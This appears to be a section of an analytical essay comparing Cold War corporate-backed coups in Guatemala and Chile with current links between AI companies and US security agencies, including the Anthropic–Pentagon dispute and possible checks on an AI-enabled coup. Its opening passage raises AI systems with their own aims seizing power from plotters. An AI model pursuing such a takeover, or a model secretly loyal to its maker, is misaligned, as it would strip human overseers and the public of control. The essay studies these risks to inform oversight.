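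Plotters who replaced human helpers with AI systems would also have few people left to supervise those systems, and might find that they had handed power to AI with other aims. This risk could deter a careful plotter, but it would make the attempts that did happen more dangerous for everyone.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) already compares the Chilean coup with a takeover plotted by an AI system itself. The comparison is loose, because the paper is about a sudden takeover with hardly any warning, whereas strikes had been spreading in Chile for months before September 1973 and the CIA knew that officers were plotting. Those officers also needed an army to follow them, an obstacle that AI might remove.

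### Signs of shared aims

In late 2026 American AI companies and security agencies did a great deal of business together, and one of the largest companies was in court against the Pentagon. None of the facts below suggests that an AI company is plotting to seize power or help anyone else do so.

The most ordinary tie between AI companies and security agencies is commercial. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Unlike ITT's informal and secret relations with the CIA, these contracts are public, and the Pentagon has the authority to sign them.

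In March 2026, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing the Washington Post, described Anthropic's model Claude as "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and in use for the bombing campaign in Iran. A closer parallel to Guatemala is the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. American forces used Claude in that operation, according to Al Jazeera, as relayed by *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

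If the report is right, an AI company's product helped the United States remove a foreign leader. But the account doesn't explain what Claude did or suggest that Anthropic knew of the operation beforehand or wanted it. United Fruit and ITT each asked the US government to act against a particular president. A company that sells general-purpose software to an army may contribute more to an operation than either of them did, without having asked for it or heard of it. The six forms of involvement suit the older cases but fit this one badly, because in all six the company decides each time whether to help.

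People also move between the companies and the agencies. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that Paul Nakasone, who had retired that year as head of the National Security Agency, would join its board. A year later the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including OpenAI's chief product officer, Meta's chief technology officer and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. Such appointments have obvious innocent purposes, since AI companies need security advice and the army needs technical advice. They still deserve attention because personal ties can give a company access to an agency, as when a telephone call from John McCone, a former CIA director, got ITT's chairman a meeting with the CIA.

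A Pentagon panel called Project Meridian raises a more direct conflict of interest. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, commissioned it on 30 September 2026 to recommend which new technologies the military should pursue. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company xAI supplies AI to the Pentagon, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups have sued, saying the panel breaks a law on open meetings and balanced membership. The case is undecided. MITRE, the non-profit contractor that runs the project, says taking part gives no company an advantage in winning contracts.

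President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the agreement is not legally enforceable, and that the chiefs of Palantir and Microsoft attended but did not sign. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set up a common auditor, so each company picks its own.

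The promised controls deal mostly with models that might do harm on their own or in the wrong hands, for example by hacking into systems that nobody told them to enter. As news reports describe them, the controls don't limit what a security agency may ask a company to do, so a company could pass an audit of every control while the government misused its model.

### Signs of conflict

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon began over limits of that kind. Its terms for Claude ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief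 executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new language, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The label also kept military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Because Hegseth had invoked two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

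In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She pointed out that Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology just before he called the company a risk. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also noted officials were still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software. She thought a government would do neither with a company it really believed was a saboteur.

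In September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It said the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorized work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

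Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. His description is much broader than the two prohibitions the courts described.

This is nearly the reverse of what happened with ITT, which pressed the CIA to do more than it wanted. The quarrel also bears on the safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A government has good reason to worry that a supplier might secretly control the models it buys, and the power to exclude such a supplier would help against secret loyalties. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning also lets the Pentagon treat an openly stated limit, such as a rule against helping with a coup, as a risk. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, which ought to exclude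 a coup, but a president seizing power would probably insist that his orders were lawful, and a company that disagreed would know it risked the same treatment as Anthropic.

The strongest cyber models may bring companies and agencies closer even while they argue about other things. Michael said in May that the government was handling Mythos separately from the Pentagon's dispute. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. Restricting such a model is sensible, since criminals could use it too. But if a security agency were the only outside user, it would have something close to the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

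On 30 September, the day after the accord, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer law, confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation counts as conflict as long as it goes ahead. If security officials asked the commission to wait, as the National Security Council did in United Fruit's antitrust case, the request would be better evidence of shared aims than any of the contracts.

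### Who could stop a plan, and who could only expose it

If an AI company and a security agency tried something illegal at home, many people would be in a position to stop or expose them. Some could act in time, as the State Department did in 1952 when it called off the CIA's plot. Others would expose the attempt too late, as Jack Anderson's source did in 1972, well after ITT had spent its money.

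**Divided agencies** are the closest parallel to 1952. The Pentagon's ban on Claude does not apply to the rest of the federal government, so officials plainly disagree about Anthropic. But a second agency can block a plan only if it knows about the plan and the plan needs something from it. In 1952 the CIA needed an export permit. In September 1970 Nixon left the State Department out of his plan, so the department had nothing to refuse. An agency that runs an AI model on its own computers may not need anyone's permission either.

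**Rival companies** are a good protection against one company that wants power for itself, because they can offer the government and the public comparable systems. But they do little to stop a government looking for help, since it can use whichever company agrees. Other American companies also gave money to Alessandri in 1970 instead of restraining ITT.

**Staff** can refuse to do the work or leak documents about it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. As with the 1952 plot in Guatemala, people withheld work that the project needed, although the Pentagon carried on with other companies. Employees could also leak documents, as somebody did with ITT's. Both depend on a company needing many people who understand what they are working on, and automation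 could reduce that number.

**Courts** can stop a government, as Judge Lin did, but only if somebody brings a case. Anthropic could sue because Hegseth had announced what he was doing to it. Nobody outside the plot could have sued over PBFORTUNE, because it was secret. Judges also often defer to the executive on security, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive, and expects it to rehear Anthropic's. Courts can also preserve evidence for later investigators. In November the judge in the Project Meridian case ordered the Pentagon to keep the panel's emails, texts and drafts.

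**The press** is the check most like the 1972 leak, because a newspaper published that leak. Reporters who learn of an operation early can sometimes prevent it, but the report about Claude and Maduro appeared only after his capture.

**Congress** could in principle stop a covert operation, as the State Department did in 1952, because it controls the money and the president has to report covert actions to it. But with Guatemala and Chile, it either learned late or didn't ask. The 1991 law might not help much with AI companies, because its rule on outside participants exempts government contractors, and an AI company selling its models to a security agency would usually be a contractor.
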